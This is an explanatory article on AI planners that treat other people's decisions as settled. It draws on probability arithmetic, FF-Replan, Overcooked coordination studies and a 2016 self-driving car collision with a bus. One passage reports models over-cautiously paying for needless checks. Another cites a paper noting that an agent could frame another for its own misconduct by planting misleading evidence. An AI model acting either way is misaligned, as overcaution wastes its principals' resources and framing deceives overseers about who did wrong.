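# When AI planners treat other people's decisions as if they were under their control

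## What it means to plan with someone else's choice

Many plans work only if somebody else agrees to them. Someone organising a concert in a village hall can choose the date, the programme and what to write to the hall's owner, but the owner decides whether the concert happens there. Most organisers know this without thinking about it, and wait for the owner's reply before printing posters.

AI systems now make plans that depend on other people's choices. A self-driving car merges into a gap that another driver must leave open, and a customer-support system asks a caller to restart a phone. Each system chooses only its own actions, but a recurring fault in such systems is to plan as though they also chose the other person's.

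A *planner* is any AI system that chooses its actions by working out what they will lead to. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, now usually a language model with tools such as a web browser. A *partner* is another person or AI system, whether friend or rival, whose choices affect whether the plan works. The planner's *partner model* is its prediction of what the partner will do in each situation, and a *best response* is the action that does best against such a prediction. A *joint plan* fixes the actions of every party, including those the planner does not control, and is fine as a proposal. A *control error* occurs when the planner acts as if a partner's free choice were settled, or were the planner's own to make. "Control error" is not an established term, and researchers in planning, game theory and robotics describe parts of the same fault under other names.

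### Three calculations

Let a stand for the planner's action, b for the partner's, and U(a, b) for how good the result is for the planner when the two combine. The planner could look for the best pair of actions:

max over a and b of U(a, b)

It could choose only its own action, and weigh each possible reply by how likely it is:

max over a of the expected value of U(a, b), with b drawn from P(b | do(a))

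Or it could guard against the worst reply:

max over a of (min over b of U(a, b))

The partner model, P(b | do(a)), is the probability that the partner does b if the planner does a. The "do" means that the planner brings a about rather than merely observing it, a distinction that matters a good deal in traffic.

Suppose the organiser has two plans. Plan A is the concert in the hall, with musicians booked in advance. It is worth 10 if the owner agrees and −4 if the owner refuses. Plan B is a smaller concert in the organiser's own garden, worth 5 whatever the owner decides. The joint calculation picks A because 10 is the highest possible result. It leaves out how likely the owner is to agree, so it would pick A even if the owner had turned down every request for ten years.

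A calculation based on a forecast uses the probability p that the owner agrees. Plan A is then worth 10p − 4(1 − p), or 14p − 4, which exceeds plan B's 5 only when p is greater than 9/14, about 0.64. The joint calculation always picks A, while the worst-case calculation compares −4 with 5 and always picks B, the garden. How much value either one loses depends on how likely the owner is to agree.

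| Chance the owner agrees | Expected value of A | Value of B | Average loss from always picking A | Average loss from always picking B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 5.8 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 5 | 0 | 3.6 |

Both formulas amount to forecasting a single reply with certainty. Searching for the best pair gives the right answer if the partner is certain to do whatever suits the planner best, and guarding against the worst does so if the partner is certain to do whatever suits the planner least.

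The harm done by a wrong forecast depends on whether the two sides want the same thing. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which an AI player plans as if the human will play perfectly. In the competitive game, the AI player expects to get 3 points against a skilled opponent, and gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative game, where the players share the score, the AI player makes a move that would earn 8 if the human replied correctly. The human chooses the other branch, and they get 1, the lowest score available.

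The organiser can often ask the owner before spending anything. If the owner's answer is reliable and the garden stays available, asking first yields 10 with probability p and 5 otherwise, minus any loss from the delay. At p = 0.5 this averages 7.5 before that loss, compared with 5 for the garden and 3 for going ahead without asking. The joint calculation gives no reason to ask, because it already assumes the owner will say yes.

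Current language models can do this sort of weighing when given the odds, though not all do it well. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner, check its work, help it or take over. Each scenario states how the partner behaves and what every option costs, so the best choice can be calculated. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 314 scenarios, or 96.9%. The other six models did so in between 56.5% and 81.5% of scenarios.

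Many of the models' mistakes were over-cautious. In 32 scenarios where a check beforehand was not worth its fee, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In one, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a trial that reduced the expected loss by 0.046. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 needless checks would have been useless even if free. The best models, then, can do the arithmetic. The scenarios do not show whether a model would sensibly estimate the odds of a partner agreeing when none are given, and a control error can occur at that earlier step.

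### When several people must agree

Now suppose the concert needs approval from the owner, the council, the fire officer, the insurer and the neighbour whose field serves as the car park. If each says yes with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. Each approval alone is well above the 9/14 threshold, but the chance of getting all five is below it, so A is now worth about 4.3, less than the garden. With four approvals the chance would be about 0.66, and A would still be slightly ahead. A planner makes the control error if it judges each partner separately as likely to agree and then treats all five approvals as settled.

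The multiplication holds only if the answers are independent, and often they are not. The insurer may follow the fire officer's decision, for example. If all five tended to say yes or no together, the chance of success could be as high as 0.9. With two independent attempts at each approval, the chance of getting each one rises to 0.99, and the chance of getting all five rises to about 0.95.

Public policy scholars have argued over a similar calculation. In the Pressman–Wildavsky model of how governments carry out policy, the odds of getting through all the approvals are so low that it is a paradox that any US federal programme succeeds. Alexander (1989) re-examined the model and concluded that the result depends on its assumptions and that its probabilities have no empirical basis. The 0.59 deserves the same caution, because it shows how fast a product of probabilities shrinks, but a real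 planner would need evidence about the particular people it depends on.

### The same error with chance in place of people

Researchers in automated planning found a version of the control error that involves no people. A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and treats the effect of every action as certain. Many real actions have uncertain effects. For example, a robot arm may lift a block or drop it. *Determinization* removes the probabilities from such a problem so that a fast classical planner can handle it.

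*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes the best-known example, a program of the same name built on a classical planner called FF. One version keeps only the most probable outcome of each action. A later version keeps every outcome but turns each into a separate action whose effect is certain. In the concert problem, "write to the owner" would become two actions, "write and receive a yes" and "write and receive a no", and the program would use the first because it serves the goal. This is the joint calculation with nature as the partner, since, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge, the program is free to select the most helpful outcome however unlikely it is.

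Keeping only the most probable outcome causes a different problem. If the owner agrees with probability 0.6, the program treats the yes as certain and picks plan A, although A is worth only 4.4. If the probability is 0.4, the program leaves out the yes and cannot plan to ask, even when asking would lose nothing. A similar failure occurred in a travel problem from a 2004 planning competition, where each step had a very small chance of success but the traveller could repeat it at will. The most-probable-outcome version ignored the successes and failed every trial, while the all-outcomes version solved every one.

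Even so, FF-Replan did well. The most-probable-outcome version won the 2004 competition, the first international one for probabilistic planning, and the all-outcomes version, run outside the contest, outperformed every official entrant in 2006. FF-Replan did well because it makes a new plan from its current state whenever something unexpected happens. In the block-stacking problems, a dropped block lies on the table until the arm picks it up again, and the all-outcomes version succeeded in every trial of all nine of the 2004 block-stacking problems.

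Two problems about flat tyres show where replanning stops helping. In the first, a driver can take a route with spare tyres along it or one without, and a flat tyre ends the journey if no spare is available. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the destination in 7 of 30 trials, while one competitor reached it in all 30. The second problem is similar, except that the driver can phone for a spare, at a price. Both versions succeeded in all 30 trials of that problem.

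Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux worked out in 2007 when ignoring the odds does damage, and *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a blog post, explains their conditions plainly: several paths lead to the goal, the planner has a real choice between them, and some choice along the way makes an avoidable dead end more likely. In *Climber*, a small test problem by Little and Thiébaux, someone is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The climber can go down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall (the story attached to the code says 50-50), or call to people below to put the ladder back. Going down unaided takes one step and calling takes two. Since the climber is more likely to survive the unaided climb than not, a planner that keeps only likely outcomes treats it as safe and chooses the shorter path, and it cannot replan after a fatal fall. The code also lists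 "ladder raised" as a certain effect of calling for help, so even the safe option relies on other people doing as the climber asks. That assumption is harmless here because a climber whom nobody helps is no worse off than before.

With people, too, the timing of a refusal matters a great deal. An organiser who hears no before paying anyone has lost only a stamp and can try the next hall, but once the organiser has paid the musicians, a new plan will not bring the money back. Unlike a roll of the dice, a person's refusal is also evidence about their next answer. In their lecture notes *Planning and Optimization*, Röger and Keller (2018) warn that a planner of this type can get stuck in a cycle. When the plan depends on a person, the planner might keep sending the same request, counting on a yes each time.

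Later methods restore some of the missing information. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, report a planner that did better than FF-Replan on many problems. It samples several possible futures and solves each one. The planner can no longer choose which future occurs, but it still solves each sample with that sample's outcomes given in advance. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, separate each action's outcomes into primary ones and exceptions, and plan in advance for up to k exceptions. The original FF-Replan corresponds to one primary outcome per action and k = 0. If a refusal counts as an exception, then with k = 1 the organiser's plan already includes a response to one refusal.

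Robotics researchers have built the partner's freedom into the planner more directly. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) treats the human as cooperative and rational but, unlike a robot, "uncontrollable". *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) extends this approach to cases where the human and robot lose sight of each other. In its main example, the two sort cubes into boxes. While the human fetches a cube from another table, the robot may put something into a box with opaque sides. The planner branches on what the human might do, tracks what the human could believe, and works out whether the robot should tell the human what it did, wait for a question, or hold a cube back and place it in plain view. Preliminary tests cover only two task domains, but the joint plan avoids the control error because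 it has branches for the human's different decisions.

### Four forms of the error

In the simplest case, the planner chooses the partner's action b as well as its own action a. It searches over both, then carries out a and expects the partner to carry out b. *Coupled planning*, a baseline that Carroll and colleagues used in a cooking game, does this and recomputes both players' moves after every step.

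A planner may treat the choice as the partner's and still overestimate its own influence on it. For example, the organiser might believe that a larger deposit will raise the owner's chance of agreeing from 0.5 to 0.9, when it will only raise it to 0.6. The organiser would then value Plan A at 8.6 when it is worth 4.4, before subtracting any cost of the deposit. In this case, the planner's estimate of P(b | do(a)) changes too much with its own action.

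The planner can also be wrong about how the partner reasons. An organiser might assume that the owner of a hall will agree to a booking because the hall is empty that evening and owners like income, when this owner cares more about a quiet night. This form is the hardest to tell from an ordinary bad forecast, and the border is not sharp. It is reasonable to draw it where the planner's theory of the partner allows only one answer, so that the plan makes no provision for the theory being wrong.

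The remaining form is to treat a request as already granted, or presumed consent as actually given. The organiser posts the letter and writes "hall booked" in the calendar before the owner replies. The mistake is in the record of the current situation, since the organiser never made a forecast. Better statistics about hall owners would therefore help prevent the misjudged deposit but not the false calendar entry.

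A planner can influence people without making a control error. Partners respond to what planners do, which is why the forecast depends on a. Suppose a plain letter has a 0.5 chance of success, while visiting the owner with a plan for keeping the noise down has a 0.8 chance but lowers plan A's value by 1. The visit makes plan A worth 14 × 0.8 − 4 − 1 = 6.2, more than the garden's 5. A planner that made the opposite mistake, assuming that people never respond to what it does, would keep the chance at 0.5, never make the visit, and choose the garden.

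Chu and Huang describe a case that comes close to planning with someone else's choice. In a scenario about contracts, the cheapest option after a partner failed was a contract that rewarded good performance. Gemini and Sonnet instead paid for a guaranteed contract, which gave more protection than the situation required.

Skill at influencing others can be dangerous even without a control error. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether language models can plan actions that lead others to hold particular beliefs, without persuading them in conversation. The paper argues that many uses of AI agents will probably need this ability, but an agent could also use it to frame another agent for its own misconduct, by leaving misleading evidence where others can easily find it and suppressing the rest. Such a plan could rest on an accurate forecast of how everyone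 else will react.

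## A cooking game in which the planner scripts its partner

*Overcooked* is a video game in which players run a kitchen together. In 2019 Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version with two cooks and one dish, onion soup, to study how AI systems cooperate with people. One of their AI players used coupled planning, meaning it worked out the best moves for both cooks and then made only its own. The researchers measured what happened when the other cook didn't follow that plan.

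### The game and its five kitchens

A cook puts three onions in a pot, waits 20 time steps for them to cook, tips the soup into a dish and carries it to the serving area. Each soup earns 20 points, and the two cooks share the score. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them, for example by picking up an onion. The cooks can see the whole kitchen but cannot talk to each other. A test game lasts 400 steps.

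The five kitchens pose different problems:

- *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* places one cook better for filling the pots and the other better for serving.
- *Coordination Ring* is a loop, where cooks who go round in opposite directions get in each other's way.
- *Forced Coordination* has a layout in which neither cook can serve a soup alone.
- *Counter Circuit* involves a long walk with each onion, unless one cook passes onions over the counter to the other.

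Passing onions over a counter is a plan that needs a partner. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the slower alternative of carrying every onion to the pot. A cook who carries the onions will get a moderate score with any partner, but never a top one. A cook who leaves them on the counter saves the walk, but the onions stay there if the partner doesn't pick them up.

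### Why replanning does not help enough

Before a game starts, the coupled planner computes the best joint route for every combination of starting points and destinations. During the game, it searches over tasks such as "get an onion" and "serve the dish" for the fastest joint plan, looking three soups ahead. It takes the first action in its own part of the plan, observes what the partner did, and recomputes the whole joint plan. To save computing time, it ignores which way the cooks are facing and never considers using the counters, so its plans are only close to optimal.

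Replanning worked well for FF-Replan when a robot arm dropped a block, because the next attempt had the same odds as the last. It protects the coupled planner less well against a partner who departs from the plan, because people have habits, and a cook who departs from it at one step will probably do so at the next. After each step, the planner updates the partner's position but not its assumptions about how the partner will act, so each new plan again assumes the partner will make the best possible moves.

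Suppose the partner is six tiles from a pot and moves only on every second step, so the walk takes 12 steps. At the start, the planner expects the partner to arrive at step 6. After six steps the partner still has three tiles to go, and the planner now expects step 9. After ten steps it expects step 11. The forecast improves only because less of the walk remains, and the planner will make the same mistake on the next walk. Carroll and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their games, where much of the coupled planner's loss seemed to come from expecting ideal movement from partners who were much slower.

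The planner can also be wrong about which job the partner will do. In one situation in *Asymmetric Advantages*, a soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The human is better placed to fill pots, so ideally the human fetches an onion while the AI player serves the soup. But the human is standing near the dishes and seems about to take one. An AI player that assumes ideal play will expect the human to turn round for the onion, and will keep walking towards its own supply of dishes. If the human takes a dish, both cooks are after the same soup and nobody is filling the second pot. The AI player may then replan and leave the soup to the human, but it has already wasted the walk.

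### Why self-play suits competition better

Carroll and colleagues also trained AI players by *self-play*, in which a system learns by playing with copies of itself. A self-play agent does not search over its partner's moves as the coupled planner does, but what it learns still depends on having a partner that behaves as it does. This dependence had mattered little in Go and the video games Dota and StarCraft, where self-play had recently produced systems that could beat human experts, even though those experts did not play like the systems' training partners.

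The paper's two small game trees give an answer. A human's mistake raises the AI player's score from 3 to 7 in the competitive game and cuts it from 8 to 1 in the cooperative one. Let q be the chance that the human replies well. In the competitive game the AI player can go left or right, and it goes right, which is worth

3q + 7(1 − q) = 7 − 4q

which is never less than 3. The AI player planned for 3, so any mistake by the human is a bonus. With a good forecast of the human's mistakes it might have found something even better on the left, but it cannot end up with less than it planned for.

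In the cooperative game it goes left, which is worth

8q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 7q

which is never more than 8. Here the AI player planned for the highest possible result, and any mistake costs it something.

A planner that assumes a perfect opponent prepares for the worst case, but one that assumes a perfect partner plans both players' actions jointly, and so mistakenly treats the partner's decisions as if they were under its control.

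Cooperation is also difficult because agents that train together can settle on private conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards. The agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, which no human partner would immediately understand. Teams of humans and AI players had done well in Dota and in a capture-the-flag game, but Carroll and colleagues suspected that this was more because of the AI players' individual skill than because of coordination.

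### An imitated human as partner

The researchers made imitations of human players so they could train and test agents without a person present at every game. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded them playing in pairs. Each game ran for about 1,200 steps. The researchers discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could achieve alone. That left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, usually about 16.

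The researchers split each kitchen's games into two sets and trained a small neural network on each by *behaviour cloning*, which means learning to predict a person's next action from the state of the game. They used one network as the training partner and held the other back as the test partner. The networks sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other over and over, so the researchers added a rule that made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

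They then trained an agent by trial and error with the training partner as its fellow cook. This agent, called the human-aware agent here, was an early attempt to use an imitated person as a training partner in deep reinforcement learning. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call the method "behavioral cloning play" and offer an alternative that needs no human games. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that robotics researchers had been planning around imperfect models of people for years.

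In most kitchens, an agent trained from the start with a competent imitation never learned to play well and let the imitation earn the points. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually moved to training with the imitation. They did not need to do this in *Forced Coordination*, where an agent that leaves all the work to its partner scores nothing.

For comparison, they trained one agent purely by self-play and another in a population of three that practised with one another. The population method repeatedly replaced the weakest agent with an altered copy of the strongest. Both kinds of agent did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the test partner, and struggled even to match the imitation. The human-aware agent generally did better than either.

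Nestorov (2023), in *Cooperative AI for Overcooked*, a bachelor's thesis, reran the experiment in two kitchens and found these average scores:

| Pair | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Population-trained agent with itself | 180 | 170 |
| Population-trained agent with test partner | 65 | 70 |
| Self-play agent with test partner | 68 | 57 |
| Imitation with test partner | 127 | 59 |
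| Human-aware agent with test partner | 119 | 143 |

In *Coordination Ring*, the self-play agent and the test partner served about three soups per game, while the human-aware agent and the test partner served about seven. In *Asymmetric Advantages*, however, plain imitation did slightly better than the human-aware agent.

The human-aware agent's score in that kitchen depended heavily on its starting position. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) lists scores for the 2019 methods from both positions. The human-aware agent scored about 73 from one side and 179 from the other, while the imitation scored about 137 from either. Carroll and colleagues think that training failed on the weaker side, producing an agent that left most of the hard work to its partner. The human-aware agent also did poorly in *Forced Coordination*, scoring 59 or 77 depending on the side, though the imitation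 scored only 21 or 31.

These agents are old, small networks that each learned to play in a single kitchen. Agashe and colleagues also tested GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI language model that had no training for the game. It outscored the human-aware agent in nine of the ten combinations of kitchen and side, though it played only one game in each.

The test favours the human-aware agent. Its training partner and the test partner were imitations made by the same method from the same group of people, so they probably resemble each other more than either resembles a new person. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) excludes agents trained with an imitation from this kind of test, because they can exploit the imitation in ways that do not carry over to real people. The test is still in use. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026)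 draws both its training and its test imitations from the 2019 games.

### Wrong expectations or unfamiliar positions?

Another possible reason the self-play agents failed is that they encountered too little variety in training. An imitated human acts more erratically than a trained agent, so an agent that practises with one encounters a wider range of situations. The human-aware agent may have benefited from this variety rather than from its partner's resemblance to a person. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility but thought it unlikely, partly because population training should also add variety and had not solved the problem.

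Later evidence further supports the idea. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents separately by self-play in each of the same five kitchens, then paired them with one another. In *Coordination Ring*, the agents averaged 214 points with copies of themselves and 96 with each other. The researchers then trained new agents whose practice games started from a wide range of positions taken from games between different agents. The new agents still practised only with themselves, but averaged 269 points in self-play and 198 with each other. In *Forced Coordination*, the gap between the two averages shrank from 61 points to 8.

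No humans took part in those pairings, so they do not show how much variety would help with a human partner. When Gessler and colleagues tried the 2019 agents by hand, they saw behaviour that looks more like confusion than misplaced trust. If a person put dishes on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. This happened even in *Cramped Room*, and with the human-aware agents too.

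The self-play results are therefore weaker evidence of a control error than they seem. Coupled planning is a better test because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a program that computes a fresh plan from any position has no trouble with unfamiliar ones. It still did much worse with the test partner than with itself. They could run it in only two kitchens because it required so much computation. *Coupled and Model-based cooperative planning in Overcooked AI*, van Veen's student project rerunning these experiments, identifies the two as *Cramped Room* and *Asymmetric Advantages*. In those kitchens, Gessler and colleagues found almost no difference in performance between agents playing with themselves and with each other. Clashing conventions are therefore an unlikely explanation for the coupled planner's worse results with the test partner, and its assumption of fast, ideal play is a more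 plausible one.

### A planner with the wrong model of its partner

The obvious remedy is to give the planner a model of how the partner actually behaves. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that uses such a model to predict the partner's next move and chooses its own moves accordingly. When its model was an exact copy of the test partner, this planner scored far higher than coupled planning did.

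When the planner used the training partner as its model, it could do worse than coupled planning. Both imitations came from human games in the same kitchen, but they differed enough to leave the cooks stuck in loops for the rest of the game, scoring little or nothing.

The loops occurred because the planner and both imitations acted without randomness. Planning around a partner who might do several things took too much computation, so the researchers made the imitations always take their most probable action. A loop could start when the two cooks met in a narrow gap and the model predicted that the partner would step aside, but the partner's actual rule was to wait. Neither cook moved, so the next step brought the same situation, prediction and choice.

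This planner also made a control error, although its model was built from human behaviour. It gave all the probability to one reply and had no plan for any other, much like the version of FF-Replan that kept only the most probable outcome. If the model had given even a modest chance to the partner waiting, walking round could have been worthwhile. The human-aware agent learned from the same kind of imperfect imitation, but its practice partner chose actions with some randomness, so the agent had to cope with more than one reply.

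The planning scores are also rough, because the researchers saved time by running these games for 100 steps and multiplying the results by four. A single soup therefore changed the reported score by 80 points. The result does show that a planner can have a fairly realistic model of people and still fail by treating its forecast as certain. It does not show that a poor model of people is generally worse than none, and the human-aware agent is evidence against that.

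### Real people adapt

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people to play with the learned agents, but not with either kind of planner. Each participant played all five kitchens with one type of agent: self-play, population-trained or human-aware. The human-aware agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two kitchens. Across all kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some kitchens, people scored significantly higher with it than pairs of people had scored together.

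The effect was smaller than with the imitated partner, and the evidence for it was weaker. One reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, noted that the error bars were clearly separated in only two kitchens. Another pointed out that people seemed to have played the kitchens in the same order every time, so practice in one could have affected how they played the next.

The researchers also left out 41 games. In some of these the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail, since participants knew they were playing with an AI system. With these games included, the advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant, but the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = .06). Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of how well willing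 partners coordinate, but it removes people who had decided not to cooperate, so we can learn little from the main result about how the agents cope with a partner who refuses.

The researchers also checked how well each agent's behaviour predicted what the people did. The imitations predicted it fairly well, but the self-play and population-trained agents did poorly. These agents were so often confident and wrong that the researchers set a minimum probability of 0.001 for the action the person actually took, to keep the calculation from breaking down. The imitations were also very poor models of people in *Forced Coordination* and *Counter Circuit*, which Carroll and colleagues think is why the human-aware agent did less well there.

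They also suggest that the gap narrowed with real people because people adapt. The self-play agent in *Asymmetric Advantages* used only the top pot. When a person started filling the bottom one, the agent waited for that person to serve the soup from the top. The human-aware agent had learned to use both pots. In *Cramped Room*, the self-play agent always carried soup to the serving area by the same route, even when someone was in the way. People learned the route and kept clear of it, which the imitated partner could not do.

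When people adapt like this, a bad assumption looks better than it is, because the shared score counts the soups each pair served but not which cook had to step aside. In *Coordination Ring*, self-play agents usually expected everyone to travel in one direction for a given part of the job. When a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way. The human-aware agent also held its course when it was carrying a dish to collect soup, but when it was bringing onions it tended to adapt to the person's route.

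## Self-driving cars that expect others to yield

When an agent in *Overcooked* held its course and its human partner didn't step aside, the pair lost a few points. A self-driving car that relies on others to yield risks a collision. On 14 February 2016, in Mountain View, California, a Google self-driving car predicted that a city bus would let it in, pulled out beside the bus and hit it.

The car, a Lexus SUV with a test driver at the wheel, was about to turn right off El Camino Real, a wide boulevard. A few weeks earlier, Google had begun programming its cars to hug the right-hand side of a wide lane before a turn, as people do, so that traffic going straight can pass on the left. The Lexus did this but had to stop because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. After the light turned green, it waited for a few vehicles to pass, then began angling back towards the middle of the lane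 at about 2 mph as the bus came up from behind at 15 mph.

Google, whose self-driving car project later became Waymo, described the collision in that month's report, *Scenes from the streets* (Waymo, 2016). The car had detected the bus approaching but "predicted that it would yield to us" because the car was ahead of it. The test driver was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same, and did not intervene. The official accident report, quoted in Crowe's *Watch Google's Self-Driving Car Hit a Bus* (2016), puts the contact about three seconds later. A bus at 15 mph travels about 20 metres in that time. Chris Urmson, who led the project, explained, "we thought the bus was going to slow down" (DW, *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus*, 2016).

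Nobody was hurt. Google accepted some responsibility and called the crash an example of the "negotiation" that constantly goes on in traffic. It guessed that the bus driver had expected the car to stay put, which is plausible because the car had signalled a right turn before moving left. The car also had little room to move into. *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Pritchard, 2016) reports that the bus's cameras showed little more than a car's length between the bus and the vehicle ahead of it.

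Google ran thousands of variations of the incident in a simulator and changed the software so that its cars would treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. This corrects the estimate for one kind of vehicle, but it would not by itself give the car a plan for when its estimate is wrong, such as creeping out only as far as it can while leaving the bus room to pass. The incident is also a weak example of a fault peculiar to machines, because the test driver made the same mistake.

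### Forecasts that leave the car out

A car could avoid such collisions by assuming that nobody will let it in, but then it would have trouble getting anywhere. Many self-driving systems come close to this assumption because they first forecast where everyone else will go, then plan a path through whatever space is left. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) call such forecasts *passive* because they don't account for what the car itself is about to do.

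Suppose a car needs a four-second gap to merge and the vehicles in the next lane are two seconds apart. A passive forecast has them staying two seconds apart, so the car waits. The forecast may be accurate, since few drivers make room for a car that isn't trying to merge. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) argue that better forecasting cannot fix this, because the forecast does not take the car's own plan into account. In the extreme case, which roboticists call the *frozen-robot problem*, every path appears blocked, so the robot stays where it is. The concert organiser who never visits the hall's owner makes the same mistake by assuming the visit would make no difference.

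Researchers therefore began to build the other driver's reaction into the plan. An early example is *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016). It models an encounter between a car and a human driver as a two-player game, using goals for the human that are learned from how people behave. The car can then choose an action partly for its effect on the other driver. Tolstaya and colleagues, mostly at Waymo, note that such work had been confined to limited driving games, and set out to do something similar with real traffic.

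Their system answers questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" They trained a neural network on recordings equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. In 95% of the training examples, the network received the path one vehicle went on to take and learned to forecast the paths of the vehicles around it. This extra information reduced its average error by about 10%. In one recorded turn, the network gave a high probability that a car would cross the junction when it didn't have the other vehicle's path. Given that path, it correctly forecast that the car would yield.

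Tolstaya and colleagues also report a case in which the method misleads. Two cars in parallel lanes slowed down at a junction because the traffic light had changed. The network could not distinguish this from one car slowing because the other did. A planner that relied on the network might predict that its own braking would make the car in the next lane brake.

### Seeing a car go and making it go

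Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, found a more dangerous form of the same confusion. The network learns what they call a *conditional prediction*:

P(human path | robot path)

This is the probability of each path the human driver might take, given that the robot car was observed to take a certain path. A planner needs an *interventional prediction*:

P(human path | do(robot path))

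Here the robot car takes the path whatever the human does, and the human finds out about it only as it happens.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Researchers record 100 encounters between a driver waiting to turn across the road and an oncoming car. In 40 of them, the oncoming driver slows down early, and 36 of the 40 waiting drivers see this and go. In the other 60, the oncoming driver doesn't slow down early, and 4 of the waiting drivers go anyway. Two of those four make the oncoming car brake late, and the other two have a near miss.

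In the recordings, the waiting driver went 40 times, and the oncoming car gave way in 38 of those cases. If a robot car takes the waiting driver's place and goes all 100 times, 40 of the oncoming drivers still slow early. If half of the other 60 brake late when they have to, as in the recordings, a total of 70 give way.

| Forecast | Chance that the oncoming car gives way |
|---|---|
| Passive, ignoring the robot's plan | 42% |
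| Conditional, treating the turn as something observed | 95% |
| Interventional, treating the turn as something imposed | 70% |

The robot's decision to go raises the chance that the oncoming driver yields from about 40% to 70%. The conditional forecast is 25 points higher, at 95%, because the human drivers in the recordings mostly went when it was already safe. A planner that uses this forecast without also waiting until it is safe expects a conflict in 5% of turns instead of 30%.

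The mathematics follows from writing out how the two cars affect each other over time. Let hₜ be the human car's position and speed at step t, and rₜ the robot car's. In ordinary traffic each driver responds to what both cars were doing a moment before, so the probability of a whole encounter is

product over t of P(hₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁) × P(rₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

In a *causal graph*, where an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, the first factor represents the arrows into the human car and the second represents the arrows into the robot car. Conditioning on the robot's path keeps both factors. The second factor then weights each possible human path by how likely an ordinary driver would have been to make the robot's moves in response to it. An ordinary driver is much more likely to make an aggressive move when the other car is already slowing, so paths on which the human slows early get most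 of the weight.

A robot that has committed itself to a path is not responding to anyone. Tang and colleagues therefore remove the arrows into the robot car, and the second factor disappears:

product over t of P(hₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

Each human move now depends only on what has already happened. Under the conditional forecast, by contrast, the robot's acceleration two seconds later is evidence about the human's current move, so the forecast drivers seem to know the robot's plan in advance.

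### Fifteen metres from the crossing

Tang and colleagues tested the difference in a simulation of two cars heading for the same crossing point. Each starts 15 m away, with the human car moving at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s. At those speeds the human would arrive after about 1.9 seconds and the robot after 3. A simulated driver gives way to whichever car is fewer seconds from the crossing, so the human has the right of way at the start. The researchers also added random variation to the driving.

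The robot tries to cross first anyway. It accelerates at 5 m/s² for one second, covering 7.5 m and reaching 10 m/s, then covers the remaining 7.5 m in 0.75 seconds. It reaches the crossing after 1.75 seconds. A human who held a steady 8 m/s would get there an eighth of a second later, so the human has to slow down because the robot won't.

The human has little time to yield. By a simple calculation that ignores random variation, the robot's time to the crossing becomes shorter than the human's only after about 0.75 seconds, when the human is 9 m away. To stop within that distance, the human would have to brake at about 3.6 m/s², more than twice the 1.5 m/s² that the simulation sets as comfortable. The human may not need to stop completely, but must still respond promptly to let the robot through.

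The researchers compared the two forecasts using 10,000 simulation runs. In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. But when the robot carried out the plan, the human sometimes didn't yield, and even when they did, they began slowing much later than in the conditional forecast.

The researchers calculated the conditional forecast by *likelihood weighting*, which fixes the robot's path, simulates the human's responses, and weights each run by how probable the robot's moves would have been for a human driver in its place. Before the weighting, the runs are the ones a planner needs, including the dangerous ones. But a human driver would hardly ever hold 10 m/s up to a crossing that the other car was about to enter, so the dangerous runs get almost no weight and the collisions drop out of the forecast.

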